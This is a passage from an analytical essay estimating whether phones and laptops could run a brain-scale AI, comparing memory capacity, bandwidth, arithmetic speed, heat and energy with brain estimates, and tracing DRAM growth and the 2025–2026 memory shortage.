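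Speculative decoding does little to speed up a mixture of experts. The method saves time because all the draft tokens use the same parameters, but in a mixture of experts, the parameters vary from token to token. Speculative decoding did not speed up Woods's program. Apple's approach might avoid this problem, since consecutive tokens share their experts. Simon found that Core Advanced includes a small model of about 9 MiB that appears, from its name, to write drafts.

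Compressing a model to fit in main memory is often better than any of these methods. Notebookcheck reports that the startup PrismML has compressed a model with 27 billion parameters to 3.9 GB, or just over 1 bit per parameter. An iPhone 17 Pro could read that file from main memory nearly 20 times a second, whereas the Gemma model of about the same size generated 3.5 tokens per second from flash. By the company's own figures, a larger 5.9 GB version keeps 95 percent of the original's performance on 15 tests. Flash becomes worthwhile for models that are too large for main memory even when compressed this way, especially if they must store a lot of knowledge.

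### A 100 TB model in flash

Woods's program uses 4 of 512 experts for each token, so it reads about 0.8 percent of them. The table applies the same share to models of other sizes, assuming a phone that always reads at 5 GB/s and keeps no experts in main memory.

| Size of the model | Device whose flash could hold it | Time to read all of it | Time to read 0.8 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | any current phone | 2 seconds | 0.016 seconds |
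| 100 GB | phone with 256 GB | 20 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| 1 TB | phone with 2 TB | 200 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 100 TB | no phone or laptop | 5.6 hours | 160 seconds |

A model at Byrnes's upper limit of 100 GB for everything an adult has learned looks manageable. Even if reading took five times as long as the table suggests, the phone could write more than one token per second. Flash therefore removes most of the difficulty that his correction created, provided that developers can build such a model as a mixture of experts. A 1 TB model would be slow but possible. A 100 TB model would be too large for a phone to store and too slow to run. To write one token per second, the phone could read only 5 GB of the model for each token, or 0.005 percent, about 1/160 of the share Woods used.

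Cannell describes the brain as a large network with only a few connections active at any moment, and over very short periods it is reasonable to compare it with a mixture of experts. At one signal per synapse per second, about 1 percent of synapses pass on a signal in any hundredth of a second, close to Woods's 0.8 percent. But different synapses are active in the next hundredth, and if the signals arrived at random, 63 percent of all synapses would be active at least once within a second. A device that copied this pattern at one byte per synapse would have to read 100 TB per second, 20,000 times what phone flash can deliver. With a tenth as many signals, phone flash would still be 2,000 times too slow.

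The reads would also be small. A cortical neuron has about 7,000 synapses, so each pulse would require reading about 7 kilobytes, a thousandth of the size of one of Woods's experts. At 10¹⁴ signals per second, the device would have to make about 14 billion separate reads every second. The brain never has to fetch its synapses' strengths, so it can use a different small part of its network at each moment, while a phone has to keep using the same part of its model for as long as possible.

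Apple's method is therefore a better guide than the brain to how a very large model might run from flash. It would work for a 100 TB model if each task needed only a small part of what the model had learned. Byrnes's example of Bob and the painting suggests that a task needs only a small part of a person's memories. It is less clear whether the same is true of synapses. One synapse may take part in many memories, but many synapses could stay silent for hours even if the average is one signal per second. If 10 GB were enough for an hour's work, a device with 100 TB of flash could load that 10 GB in two seconds whenever the task changed.

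## Whether bandwidth, arithmetic or energy sets the speed

Once a device has loaded 10 GB of parameters into main memory, it must read them, do arithmetic with them and get rid of the heat for each token it writes. Reading usually takes the most time, though heat can slow a phone considerably within minutes. Arithmetic becomes the limit only when the device does many calculations with each parameter it reads.

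### The speed limit for writing

Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RooflineBench*, compare the two times for a single token:

reading time = N × b / B

arithmetic time = 2N / P

N is the number of parameters the model uses for the token, b is the number of bytes per parameter, B is the memory bandwidth, and P is the arithmetic speed in FLOP/s. The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A processor can read and calculate at the same time, so the longer of the two times sets the speed. When reading takes longer, the limit is

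tokens per second ≤ B / (N × b)

A model with 3 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 1.5 GB, all of which must be read from memory for each token. An iPhone 17 Pro, with a memory bandwidth of 76.8 GB/s, needs 19.5 milliseconds to do this, so it can write at most 51 tokens per second. Each token also takes 6 billion arithmetic operations, which a chip doing 17.5 trillion per second finishes in 0.34 milliseconds. The chip would be idle 98 percent of the time while data arrived from memory.

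Those two speeds are theoretical maximums from different phones. The 17.5 trillion figure is the peak for the Neural Engine, Apple's AI processor, in the older iPhone 16 Pro, according to *iPhone 17* (2025), a blog post by Argmax, which sells speech-recognition software. Argmax's software reached more than 15 trillion. On the same task, the Neural Engines in the iPhone 17 line were at most 15% faster, so a figure for the newer phone would hardly change the result.

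Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, measured memory and arithmetic speeds on one phone, the Xiaomi 15 from 2024. Its neural processing unit (NPU), the part of the chip designed for AI, like Apple's Neural Engine, read main memory at 39.7 GB/s and did 7.96 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At those speeds, the 3-billion-parameter model would spend 38 milliseconds reading memory and 0.75 milliseconds doing arithmetic, a ratio of about 50 to 1.

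On the phone's general processor, or CPU, memory reading takes longer than arithmetic by a much smaller margin. The CPU read memory faster, at 57 to 60 GB/s, so reading the model would take about 25 milliseconds per token. But it processed a prompt for a model of this size at only 115 tokens per second, which suggests that the arithmetic takes about 9 milliseconds per token.

### When one reading serves many tokens

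In the iPhone example, fetching the parameters from memory takes 57 times as long as the arithmetic. If the phone used each parameter for more than 57 tokens per fetch, arithmetic would become the limit. This happens in prefill, when the model processes a long prompt. The measured arithmetic speed of the Xiaomi 15's NPU would allow at most about 1,300 prompt tokens per second with a 3-billion-parameter model. It reached 656, which is 24 times the phone's best speed when generating text.

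A phone could also write several answers at once. For example, it might make 50 attempts at a math problem and choose the most common result. Each parameter it fetched would serve all 50, so the attempts would take little longer than one. But each attempt needs its own stored intermediate results. Qwen3-4B saves about 147 kilobytes of these per token, so 50 attempts of 2,000 tokens would take up about 15 GB, more than a 12 GB phone can hold. Patel and Singh (2026) add in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that the device must also read each answer's intermediate results separately. Bandwidth therefore still limits that part of the work, however many answers the phone writes at once.

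Speculative decoding, which checks a whole draft with one reading of the model, can also speed up a model that is already in main memory. The speedup depends on which processor checks the draft. On the phone that Wang and colleagues used, each extra draft token took about 27 milliseconds to check. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that works out to about 0.6 trillion operations per second, which is close to the speed of the Xiaomi's CPU in prefill and far below that of its NPU. A phone that checked drafts on an NPU should be able to use longer drafts.

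Some experimental language models, called diffusion models, write a block of tokens in parallel and then revise it. *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* (2026) reports that moving one of these models to a phone's NPU reduced its power use and its energy per request. Moving an ordinary Llama model there increased power use, because writing one token at a time gave the NPU too little work.

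### Long contexts

Long contexts slow writing because the device has to reread the intermediate results along with the parameters. If the context has c tokens and the model saves k bytes for each, the limit becomes

tokens per second ≤ B / (N × b + c × k)

Qwen3-4B takes up 2 GB at 4 bits per weight. After about 13,600 tokens, its intermediate results take up another 2 GB and the maximum speed has halved. At 32,000 tokens, an iPhone 17 Pro would have to read 6.7 GB for each new token, which lowers the maximum from 38 tokens per second to 11. This matters for a small model that looks up facts, because the text it retrieves stays in the context.

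A model's design strongly affects how much memory a long context needs. By Patel and Singh's figures, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters would need 68.7 GB for a context of 128,000 tokens, while Llama 3 with 8 billion would need 17.2 GB. Llama 3 needs less because several of its attention heads, the units that process information from earlier tokens, share one set of saved results.

Bi and colleagues found that requests with long prompts and short answers came closest to the arithmetic limit. They calculated speed from the time the whole request took, so the result probably reflects the phase when the model reads the prompt. It doesn't mean that a long context makes arithmetic the limit while the model writes.

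### How close real devices come to the limit

In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) tested four Nvidia data-center chips, each generating one answer at a time, as a phone would. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B at 16 bits per parameter with a context of 2,048 tokens.

| Chip | Peak bandwidth | Share of it that the model used |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 GB/s | 81% |
| L40S | 864 GB/s | 72% |
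| A100 | 2,039 GB/s | 31% |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 27% |

The H100's memory is 11 times as fast as the L4's, but the chip generated tokens only about four times as fast. Chen attributes this to launch overhead, the time the CPU takes to start each of the many small calculations a graphics processor does for each token. This overhead is about the same whatever the speed of the memory, so it takes up a larger share of each token's time on a fast chip.

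To test the explanation, Chen had the chips record the sequence of calculations once and replay it without waiting for the CPU. The H100 became 26 percent faster and the L4 only 3 percent faster. Launch overhead therefore does slow the chips, but without it the H100 still reaches only about 34 percent of its peak bandwidth, so most of the gap must have another cause.

Software also determines how much quantization speeds up a device. Storing the model at 4 bits instead of 16 should have cut the L4's time per token from 62 milliseconds to about 16. One widely used program took 59 milliseconds, another took 45, and a third, with code written for this type of chip, took 17. A 4-bit model always takes up less space, but it generates text faster only if the program can unpack the parameters quickly.

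Phones and most laptops have memory speeds closer to the L4's than to the H100's, so they should come fairly near their limits. A gaming card with 1,792 GB/s may fall well short of its limit. Cai and colleagues tested four Android phones with Llama 3.2-3B at 4 bits, and the table shows the best speed for each.

| Phone | Writing | Reading a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi 17 | 29.9 tokens/s | 616 tokens/s |
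| OnePlus 15 | 30.5 tokens/s | 815 tokens/s |
| Xiaomi 15 | 27.1 tokens/s | 656 tokens/s |
| Xiaomi 14 | 23.7 tokens/s | 440 tokens/s |

(The table leaves out a faster prompt-reading method that made the model's predictions much worse.)

The bandwidth that Cai and colleagues measured limits the Xiaomi 15 to about 40 tokens per second. The phone's actual speed of 27 tokens per second is roughly 70 percent of that limit, not far below the L4's share.

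All four phones generated text fastest on the CPU, even though the NPU can do far more arithmetic per second. The NPU reads main memory more slowly and also loses time communicating with the CPU. Each exchange takes 20 to 30 microseconds, while many of the steps in generating a token take the NPU only 1 to 3. A phone's advertised operations per second are therefore a poor guide to how fast it generates text.

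### Heat

Cai and colleagues cooled each phone's battery below 28°C before every test, and none of the phones slowed down because of heat. Phones in ordinary use aren't cooled this way. They have no fan, and the back of the case should stay below about 42°C to be comfortable to hold. As a phone warms up, its software slows the processors.

*LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two phones ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, generating a long essay 20 times in a row with one second of rest between essays. The iPhone 16 Pro started at 40.5 tokens per second, slowed to about 25 by the fourth essay, a couple of minutes into the test, and ended at 23.7, a loss of 42 percent. The model takes up about 0.75 GB, so at the final speed the phone was reading only about 18 GB/s. That is far below the bandwidth of any recent flagship, so by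 then heat was limiting the speed rather than bandwidth.

The Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed by only about 15 percent, from 12.2 tokens per second to 10.4. But the team had turned off its screen and chosen settings to keep it cool, because in earlier runs the phone had overheated and its graphics processor had dropped to its lowest speed. They tested only one phone of each type. The room was at 22°C, so a phone in a pocket or in the sun could slow down more.

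Letting the phone rest may not help. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), researchers trained a model on a phone, which is more demanding than running one, and heat cut the initial speed by about half. They tried pausing for one or three seconds after each step, and resting for two minutes after every ten. The pauses cooled the phone and made the next steps faster, but each second of rest saved only about half a second of computing, so the phone did less work per hour on every schedule with pauses than it did running continuously.

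Better cooling should help more. The iPhone 17 Pro has a vapor chamber, a sealed metal compartment that spreads heat away from the processor. Argmax calls it highly effective for long AI tasks, though its evidence is a video comparison without figures. Even a 42 percent loss of speed is a slowdown of less than a factor of two. Heat matters a good deal for how useful today's small models are, but it is a minor part of any gap between a phone and a brain.

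### Energy per token

Cai and colleagues measured energy use with counters built into the phones' chips. Writing one token on the CPU took 0.2 to 0.3 joules with a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.4 to 0.5 joules with a 7-billion-parameter one. Reading a prompt token with the smaller model took about 0.01 joules on the NPU. *MNN-AECS* (2025) likewise reports that a Xiaomi 15 Pro used 16 to 26 times as much energy to write answers as to read the prompts.

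Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, measured energy at the battery of a Galaxy S25 Ultra and got much higher figures. An answer of up to 100 tokens took about 50 joules with a half-billion-parameter model and more than 300 with a 9-billion-parameter model. The larger model therefore used at least 3 joules per token, about five times what Cai and colleagues' results suggest for its size. Part of the difference may be that a battery measurement includes the memory chips and power-supply losses, while the counters cover the processor chip. Ehsani and colleagues also ran the models on eight processor cores, which may be less efficient.

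A 5,000 mAh battery, the size in the S25 Ultra, holds about 69,000 joules. Writing 5,000 tokens of reasoning would use about 2 percent of it with a 3-billion-parameter model at 0.25 joules per token, or 22 percent with a 9-billion-parameter model at 3 joules per token. If energy grows in proportion to model size, a 10 GB model at 4 bits per parameter would use between a tenth and a half of the battery, depending on which team's measurements are more accurate. A phone could answer a few hard questions on one charge, but it couldn't run such a model all day without a charger.

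Using fewer parameters for each token saves energy as well as time. Ehsani and colleagues also tested OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters, and found that it used about as much energy as ordinary models with 1 to 2 billion.

Running the chips more slowly can help too. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EnerInfer*, lowered the speeds of a phone's NPU and memory, which cut the power used by 44 percent and yielded 38 percent more tokens per joule. The phone still wrote more than 10 tokens per second. People read about 5 tokens per second on average, so someone following the answer would not notice the slowdown unless the model wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning first.

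### How much of the energy goes on moving data

Cannell's explanation of the brain's design relies on the energy needed to move data, and the usual figures for chips seem to support him. Patel and Singh estimate that fetching 64 bits from main memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an arithmetic operation takes a few picojoules. At 20 to 40 picojoules per bit, reading a 4-bit parameter takes 80 to 160 picojoules, and the two operations that use it take less than 10. Moving data would then account for about 90 percent of the energy or more. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) assumes 20 picojoules per bit and calculates that a 14 GB model needs 2.24 joules per token just to read its parameters.

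These figures are probably too high for current phones. Patel and Singh's come from an older generation of chips. In Tummalapalli and colleagues' test, the Galaxy S24 Ultra used about 0.146 joules per token in total with a model of about 0.75 GB. At 20 picojoules per bit, reading the model from memory would take 0.12 joules of that, leaving very little for the processors, even though they had reached more than 60°C. At 40 picojoules, reading would take more energy than the phone used. The total comes from the phone's battery gauge, which is not very precise, but the gauge would have to be badly wrong for 40 picojoules to fit.

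None of these teams measured the memory's share of the energy separately. Reading from memory may still take the largest share, and if so, a phone can't make full use of faster memory for long. At 5 picojoules per bit, reading 115 GB every second would draw 4.6 watts, while the S24 Ultra averaged 1.6 watts during its test. Energy would then limit the usable bandwidth, because the phone can keep reading only as fast as it can get rid of the heat.

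### How much arithmetic the brain does

To compare a phone's shortfall in memory with its shortfall in arithmetic, we need an estimate of how much arithmetic the brain does. The best known is from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He saw less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed.

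One of Carlsmith's methods, like Byrnes's, starts from the signals that pass through synapses. Carlsmith allowed for 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second across the brain and 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Byrnes assumed one operation per signal, and his figure of 10¹⁴ is toward the lower end of that range. The range is wide because nobody knows how much of what happens inside a neuron a program would have to imitate. Carlsmith estimated only arithmetic, so a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might still have too little memory.

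### Which shortfall is largest

The next table compares these requirements with a phone that has 12 GB of main memory, a bandwidth of 115 GB/s and an arithmetic speed of 17.5 trillion FLOP/s. The memory and bandwidth figures are for the iPhone 18 Pro, but the arithmetic speed is for the older iPhone 16 Pro, so the shortfall in arithmetic may be smaller than the table shows.

| Memory a human-level AI needs | Shortfall in capacity | Shortfall in bandwidth | Shortfall in arithmetic |
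|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TB | 8,300 times | 870 times | 6 to 57 times |
| 100 GB | 8 times | 3 to 87 times | 6 to 57 times |
| 10 GB | none, if nothing else uses the memory | none to 9 times | 6 to 57 times |

The lower arithmetic figure is based on Byrnes's estimate and the higher one on Carlsmith's. The bandwidth figure in the first row is Cannell's 10¹⁴ bytes per second. In the other rows, the lower bandwidth figure is for an AI that reads everything it has learned once in each 0.3-second thought, and the higher one is for 100 readings per second, which Byrnes thought would very likely be enough.

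If an AI has to match the brain's synapses, memory is the main obstacle. The phone's shortfall in memory capacity is at least 140 times its shortfall in arithmetic. Even at the top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the phone's arithmetic would be too slow by a factor of about 5,700, which is still smaller than the shortfall in capacity.

If 10 GB is enough, arithmetic may be the main obstacle, except in the table's case where the AI needs 100 readings per second but only Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. In that case, the bandwidth shortfall is slightly larger. At 100 GB, any of the three could be the main obstacle. Flash storage could provide the capacity, but it would increase the bandwidth shortfall unless the AI needed only a small part of its knowledge at a time.

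A desktop computer gives a similar result. An RTX 4090 graphics card can read 10 GB the full 100 times per second. Its arithmetic speed is close to Byrnes's estimate but only about a twelfth of Carlsmith's. If Byrnes is right about memory, his forecast for gaming PCs depends a good deal on how much arithmetic the AI needs.

However, a 10 GB program can reach these levels of arithmetic only if it uses each parameter many times. The phone in the table can do about 150 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but a language model writing an answer at 4 bits per parameter does only four per byte. Even if it read all 10 GB 100 times per second, it would do only 4 × 10¹² operations per second, well within the phone's capacity, so bandwidth would be the limit.

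Carlsmith's estimate, with the same 100 readings, implies 1,000 operations per byte. Image-recognition networks can reuse their weights this heavily, and the brain may also repeat many of its calculations, using separate synapses each time. If reasoning doesn't need that repetition, a 10 GB AI could need much less arithmetic than the brain, and memory bandwidth would again set its speed.

A phone with too little main memory can't run the model at all unless it can use flash, but one with too little bandwidth or arithmetic speed can still run it slowly. A phone 6 times too slow would take two days to do what a person does in an eight-hour workday, and one 57 times too slow would take 19 days, plugged into a charger for nearly all of that time.

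## Whether phones and laptops will gain enough memory

A model that is too big for this year's phone may fit on a later one. A phone with 12 GB of main memory would need about three doublings to reach 100 GB, Byrnes's upper limit for what an adult has learned, and about 13 to reach 100 TB, or one byte for each of the brain's synapses. If memory doubled every two years, a phone would have 100 GB in 2032 and 100 TB in 2052. Phones used to gain memory faster than that, but growth has slowed a great deal, and since late 2025 a worldwide shortage has nearly stopped it in flagship phones.

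### Fifteen years of growth

The table shows when the best iPhone gained memory. The capacities for the first two phones come from Design & Reuse's *DRAM Content Rises and Becomes More Uniform in Smartphones* (2012). The bandwidths are theoretical maximums.

| Year | Phone | Main memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | iPhone 4S | 0.5 GB | 6.4 GB/s |
| 2012 | iPhone 5 | 1 GB | 8.5 GB/s |
| 2015 | iPhone 6s | 2 GB | 25.6 GB/s |
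| 2020 | iPhone 12 Pro | 6 GB | 34 GB/s |
| 2023 | iPhone 15 Pro | 8 GB | 51 GB/s |
| 2025 | iPhone 17 Pro | 12 GB | 77 GB/s |
| 2026 | iPhone 18 Pro | 12 GB | about 115 GB/s |

Over 15 years, memory capacity doubled every 3.3 years on average and bandwidth every 3.6 years. Because they grew at similar rates, the newest iPhone can read its whole memory about 10 times per second, compared with 13 times in 2011. If both keep growing at these rates, a future phone will be able to hold a bigger model, but a model that fills its memory will generate text no faster than one that fills a phone's memory today.

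Some Android phones have more memory. According to Kárník (2026), in *Apple jde proti proudu*, phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip can have up to 24 GB, with a bandwidth of about 85 GB/s.

Memory growth in the average phone has slowed much more. The next table combines estimates from three market research firms. The 2010 and 2012 figures come from IHS, and the 2016 figure follows from a TrendForce forecast in I-Connect007's *Average Memory Content for Smartphones to Grow 33.4% Annually*. The rest come from Counterpoint Research's *Smartphones Beat DRAM Drum to Meet Performance Demand* and *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025*.

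| Period | Average main memory | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 0.2 to 0.67 GB | 1.2 years |
| 2012–2016 | 0.67 to 2.4 GB | 2.2 years |
| 2016–2020 | 2.4 to 5 GB | about 4 years |
| 2020–2025 | 5 to 8.4 GB | 6.7 years |

The firms count phones differently, and the 2012 figure was a forecast, but such errors could hardly explain a more than fivefold slowdown.

Laptops show an even bigger difference between the best models and the ordinary ones. In 2012, the first MacBook Pro with a Retina display came with 8 GB of memory, or up to 16 GB as an option. The cheapest MacBook Pro now has 16 GB, so its memory has doubled once in 14 years. The maximum has doubled three times, to 128 GB, but hasn't risen since it reached that level in 2023. Top bandwidth rose from about 26 GB/s to 614 GB/s because the connection to memory became four times as wide and now makes six times as many transfers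 per second.

Memory can grow much faster when buyers will pay for it. The memory on Google's data center AI chips grew from 16 GB in 2017 to 192 GB in 2025, doubling every 2.2 years. Their memory bandwidth grew at the same rate, but their arithmetic speed doubled every 1.4 years, so even these chips have less bandwidth per operation than before.

### The price of a gigabyte

AI Impacts estimated in 2020 that the price of DRAM had fallen tenfold every five years since 1957, but that the decline had slowed since 2010 to about tenfold every 14 years. At the slower rate, the price halves every 4.2 years. The best iPhone's memory has doubled every 4.3 years since 2015, so Apple seems to have spent a fairly steady amount on memory per phone and bought more as it got cheaper.

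The price falls more slowly now partly because DRAM cells are hard to shrink. A cell stores a bit as a small electric charge in a capacitor. A smaller capacitor holds less charge, and with too little charge the chip can't reliably tell a 1 from a 0. Manufacturers have compensated by making capacitors taller as they made them narrower. The capacitors are now so tall and thin that making them even narrower and taller is difficult and expensive.

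Phone makers spent an average of $19.48 per phone on DRAM in early 2011 and $11.81 a year later, according to IHS figures in Tom's Hardware's *DRAM Loses Out in Smartphone Market Growth* (2012). Given the average amount of memory per phone, that works out to about $43 per gigabyte in 2011 and $18 in 2012. In 2026, GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, put the price of LPDDR5, a low-power DRAM for phones, at nearly $20 per gigabyte, citing price data from TrendForce. These figures are rough and ignore inflation, but they suggest that phone memory cost about as much per gigabyte in 2026 as in 2012.

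Most of that reversal happened within a year. IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) reports that the cost of DRAM and flash rose by more than 300 percent in the year to August. At that rate, a gigabyte that costs $20 now would have cost less than $5 a year earlier, and the price of 12 GB would have risen from under $60 to $240.

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

The cause is demand from data centers. AI companies are buying huge amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of DRAM chips placed next to the processor. MacRumors' *DRAM Shortage Will Cause 'Seismic Shift' in Smartphone Market* (2026) reports that manufacturers are prioritizing HBM over memory for consumer devices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will account for 47 percent of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent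 in 2027.

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had 87 percent of the DRAM market by revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to United Daily News (聯合新聞網), a Taiwanese news site. If all three give priority to data centers, phone makers have few other suppliers to turn to.

In the first quarter of 2026, the contract price of 8 GB of DRAM with 256 GB of flash was nearly three times what it had been a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *Memory price surge threatens global smartphone production in 2026* (2026). Memory's share of the cost of a phone's parts rose from the usual 10–15 percent to 30–40 percent. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26* (2026) estimated that the price of LPDDR5X, the faster memory in recent flagship phones, rose another 78–83 percent in the second quarter.

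IDC (2025) predicted in December that new flagship phones would stay at 12 GB of memory instead of moving to 16 GB. TrendForce reported in May that 12 GB was becoming the norm for expensive phones and that fewer had 16 GB. Mid-range phones were going back to 8 GB, and the cheapest mostly had about 4 GB.

TrendForce still expected the average memory in phones to rise by 10 percent in 2026, to 8.5 GB. Makers are dropping phones with 2 or 3 GB, and IDC found that sales of phones under $100 fell by almost 60 percent in the second quarter. Losing these phones can raise the average even if no other model gains memory.

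Apple has a reason to add memory anyway. Its most powerful on-device model needs 12 GB, so the standard iPhone 17, with 8 GB, can't run the features that depend on it. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 to Pack 12GB of RAM for Smarter Siri Features* (2026) reported in June that the standard iPhone 18, due in the first half of 2027, would have 12 GB at the same price. But *iPhone 18 and iPhone 18e May Get A20 Chip* (Levytam, 2026) relayed a claim in December that it would have only 9 GB. Both reports are unconfirmed. If the later one is right, even one of the richest phone makers has decided that another 3 GB per phone isn't worth the cost.

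Laptop makers have similar problems. Makers of thin laptops with memory soldered to the main board have little room to reduce that memory, according to TelecomLead's *Smartphone buyers to face higher prices and fewer hardware upgrades in 2026*. In its outlook for the last quarter of 2026, reported by United Daily News (聯合新聞網), TrendForce warns that the supply of DRAM for PCs may shrink in 2027. Brands have also reduced the flash storage in mainstream laptops, which leaves less space for a model that runs from flash.

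Forecasters disagree about when the shortage will end. In November, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), TrendForce expected price increases to keep shrinking through 2027 but still leave prices 8 to 31 percent higher at the end of that year than at the start. Counterpoint expected prices to level off around the middle of 2027. IDC expects supply to stabilize only in 2028 and doubts that prices will return to their 2025 level.

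Memory prices also rose sharply in 2017, and phones continued to gain memory afterward. This shortage, too, could delay memory gains by only a few years. But phone makers now compete for chips with data centers, which get more use out of each gigabyte because many users share it. As long as people want more AI than data centers can supply, cloud companies can afford to pay more than phone makers.

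### Memory that is coming

Most ways of improving memory increase bandwidth more than capacity. Manufacturers can raise bandwidth by widening the connection, increasing the number of transfers per second, or both.

**LPDDR6**, which the standards body JEDEC published in 2025, allows up to 14.4 billion transfers per second on each line, compared with 9.6 billion in the iPhone 17 Pro. One bit in nine carries information other than data, so a 96-bit connection would deliver about 154 GB/s at top speed. At the standard's lowest speed, it would deliver 114 GB/s, no more than the iPhone 18 Pro's estimated bandwidth. Sohail (2026), in *A20 Pro Won't Break Apple's Long-Held Tradition*, reported before that phone's launch that Apple would use a wider connection this year instead of LPDDR6.

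**Wide mobile DRAM** takes this further by stacking chips and using many more connections, each running fairly slowly to save energy. Samsung said in 2025 that the first phones with its version would arrive in 2028, and gave targets of more than 200 GB/s and 1.9 picojoules per bit. At that energy per bit, reading at 200 GB/s would take about 3 watts, nearly twice the average power of the whole Galaxy S24 Ultra in Tummalapalli and colleagues' test. A phone might therefore be able to read this fast only in short bursts.

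**High-bandwidth flash** could also add capacity. The flash maker Sandisk plans to stack flash chips as HBM stacks DRAM, and to read many small sections of each chip in parallel. It says each stack will hold 512 GB and deliver 1,600 GB/s, and claims 8 to 16 times the capacity of HBM at a similar cost. Frequent writing wears flash out, but a device only needs to read a model whose parameters are fixed. Sandisk aimed to provide samples in the second half of 2026 and expected the first AI hardware with these stacks in early 2027.

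The first versions are for data centers, and a phone version would have to use far less power. Even with a tenth of the bandwidth, it would read about 32 times as fast as phone flash does now. A phone could then run a 100 GB mixture-of-experts model from flash at a comfortable speed. This would help more than any likely increase in a phone's DRAM.

Laptops with large shared memory are already on sale. They use the same kind of DRAM as phones, with more chips and a wider connection, and a laptop has the space, battery and cooling for this.

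### How long the doublings would take

The table shows when a phone with 12 GB in 2026 would reach 100 GB and 100 TB at each of the rates measured above. Reaching 100 GB takes log₂(100/12) ≈ 3.06 doublings, and reaching 100 TB takes log₂(100,000/12) ≈ 13.02.

| Rate of growth | Time to double | 100 GB | 100 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data-center chips, 2017–2025 | 2.2 years | 2033 | 2055 |
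| Best iPhone, 2011–2026 | 3.3 years | 2036 | 2069 |
| Best iPhone, 2015–2026 | 4.3 years | 2039 | 2081 |
| Average phone, 2020–2025 | 6.7 years | 2046 | 2113 |

The third row is the most reasonable guide for flagship phones because it leaves out the fast growth of the early years and agrees with the long-run fall in price. The last row may describe the next few years better. The dates for 100 GB are plausible because they require only three more doublings, and the best iPhone's memory has doubled more than four times since 2011. The dates for 100 TB assume that a trend measured over 15 years or less will continue for decades, so we can conclude little from them except that 100 TB is a very long way off.

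A smaller model would fit much sooner. The 17.5 GB model based on Byrnes's corrected estimate would need a phone with about 35 GB of memory if half stayed free for other uses. Going from 12 GB to 35 GB takes about one and a half doublings, or 5 to 10 years at the rates in the last three rows. An Android phone with 24 GB could hold the model today, leaving 6.5 GB for other uses.

The best laptops have 128 GB of memory, so they can already hold 100 GB. Reaching 100 TB would take 9.6 more doublings, which would last until about 2071 if laptop memory kept growing at its average rate since 2012.

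Flash storage should reach 100 TB sooner than main memory will. The largest iPhone storage option grew from 64 GB in 2011 to 2 TB in 2025, doubling every 2.8 years. At that rate, a phone could store 100 TB in about 2042. But the average phone is gaining flash far more slowly. TrendForce, in figures on DRAMeXchange, expects growth of only 4.8 percent in 2026. Reading a model that large would also be too slow unless flash became much faster.

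### What could break the trend

**Cost.** Before the shortage, 100 GB of phone memory would have cost up to $500. At $20 per gigabyte, it would cost $2,000, more than three times the $581 that IDC expects the average phone to sell for this year, and 100 TB would cost $2 million. If the price first returned to $5 per gigabyte and then halved every 4.2 years, 100 GB would take about 13 more years to fall to what 12 GB cost before the shortage. If the price stays well above its 2025 level, as IDC expects, this will take years longer.

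Recent DRAM chips hold very roughly 0.4 gigabits per square millimeter, so 100 GB takes about 20 square centimeters of silicon. Manufacturers could fit that in a phone by stacking thin chips. 100 TB would take about 2 square meters, nearly 200 times the area of the phone. No announced stacking technology would fit that much silicon in a phone, so manufacturers would need far smaller memory cells or a different kind of memory.

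Heat is a bigger obstacle to using 100 GB of memory in a phone than fitting it in, unless most of the model can stay idle at any moment. An AI that reads 100 GB once every 0.3 seconds needs 333 GB/s. Even at Samsung's target of 1.9 picojoules per bit, reading at that speed would draw about 5 watts, not counting the processor's arithmetic, and a phone would soon have to slow down. Laptops can handle more heat because they have fans.

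Most people don't yet choose a phone for its AI. In *On-Device AI Models Will Be The New Reason to Upgrade Your Phone*, Dubach cites surveys in which only 17 percent of Americans called AI a major influence on what they buy and half of users were unwilling to pay extra for it. Dubach still expects the size of the on-device model to become a main selling point within two generations of phones. But Choi (2025), in *memory solutions for genai part 19 smartphone memory capacity trend*, found phone makers more interested in selling a larger number of AI phones than in making the AI on each phone do more.

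The shortage gives manufacturers another reason not to add memory. TrendForce says that phone brands are working with app developers to reduce memory use and are relying more on the cloud. Anyone with a good connection can already use a model far larger than a phone could hold. More people would have a reason to pay for 100 GB of memory if they wanted privacy, needed to work offline, or found that an AI on their own device could do something a cloud AI could not. Otherwise, manufacturers may be able to build a phone with that much memory many years before they think it is worth selling.
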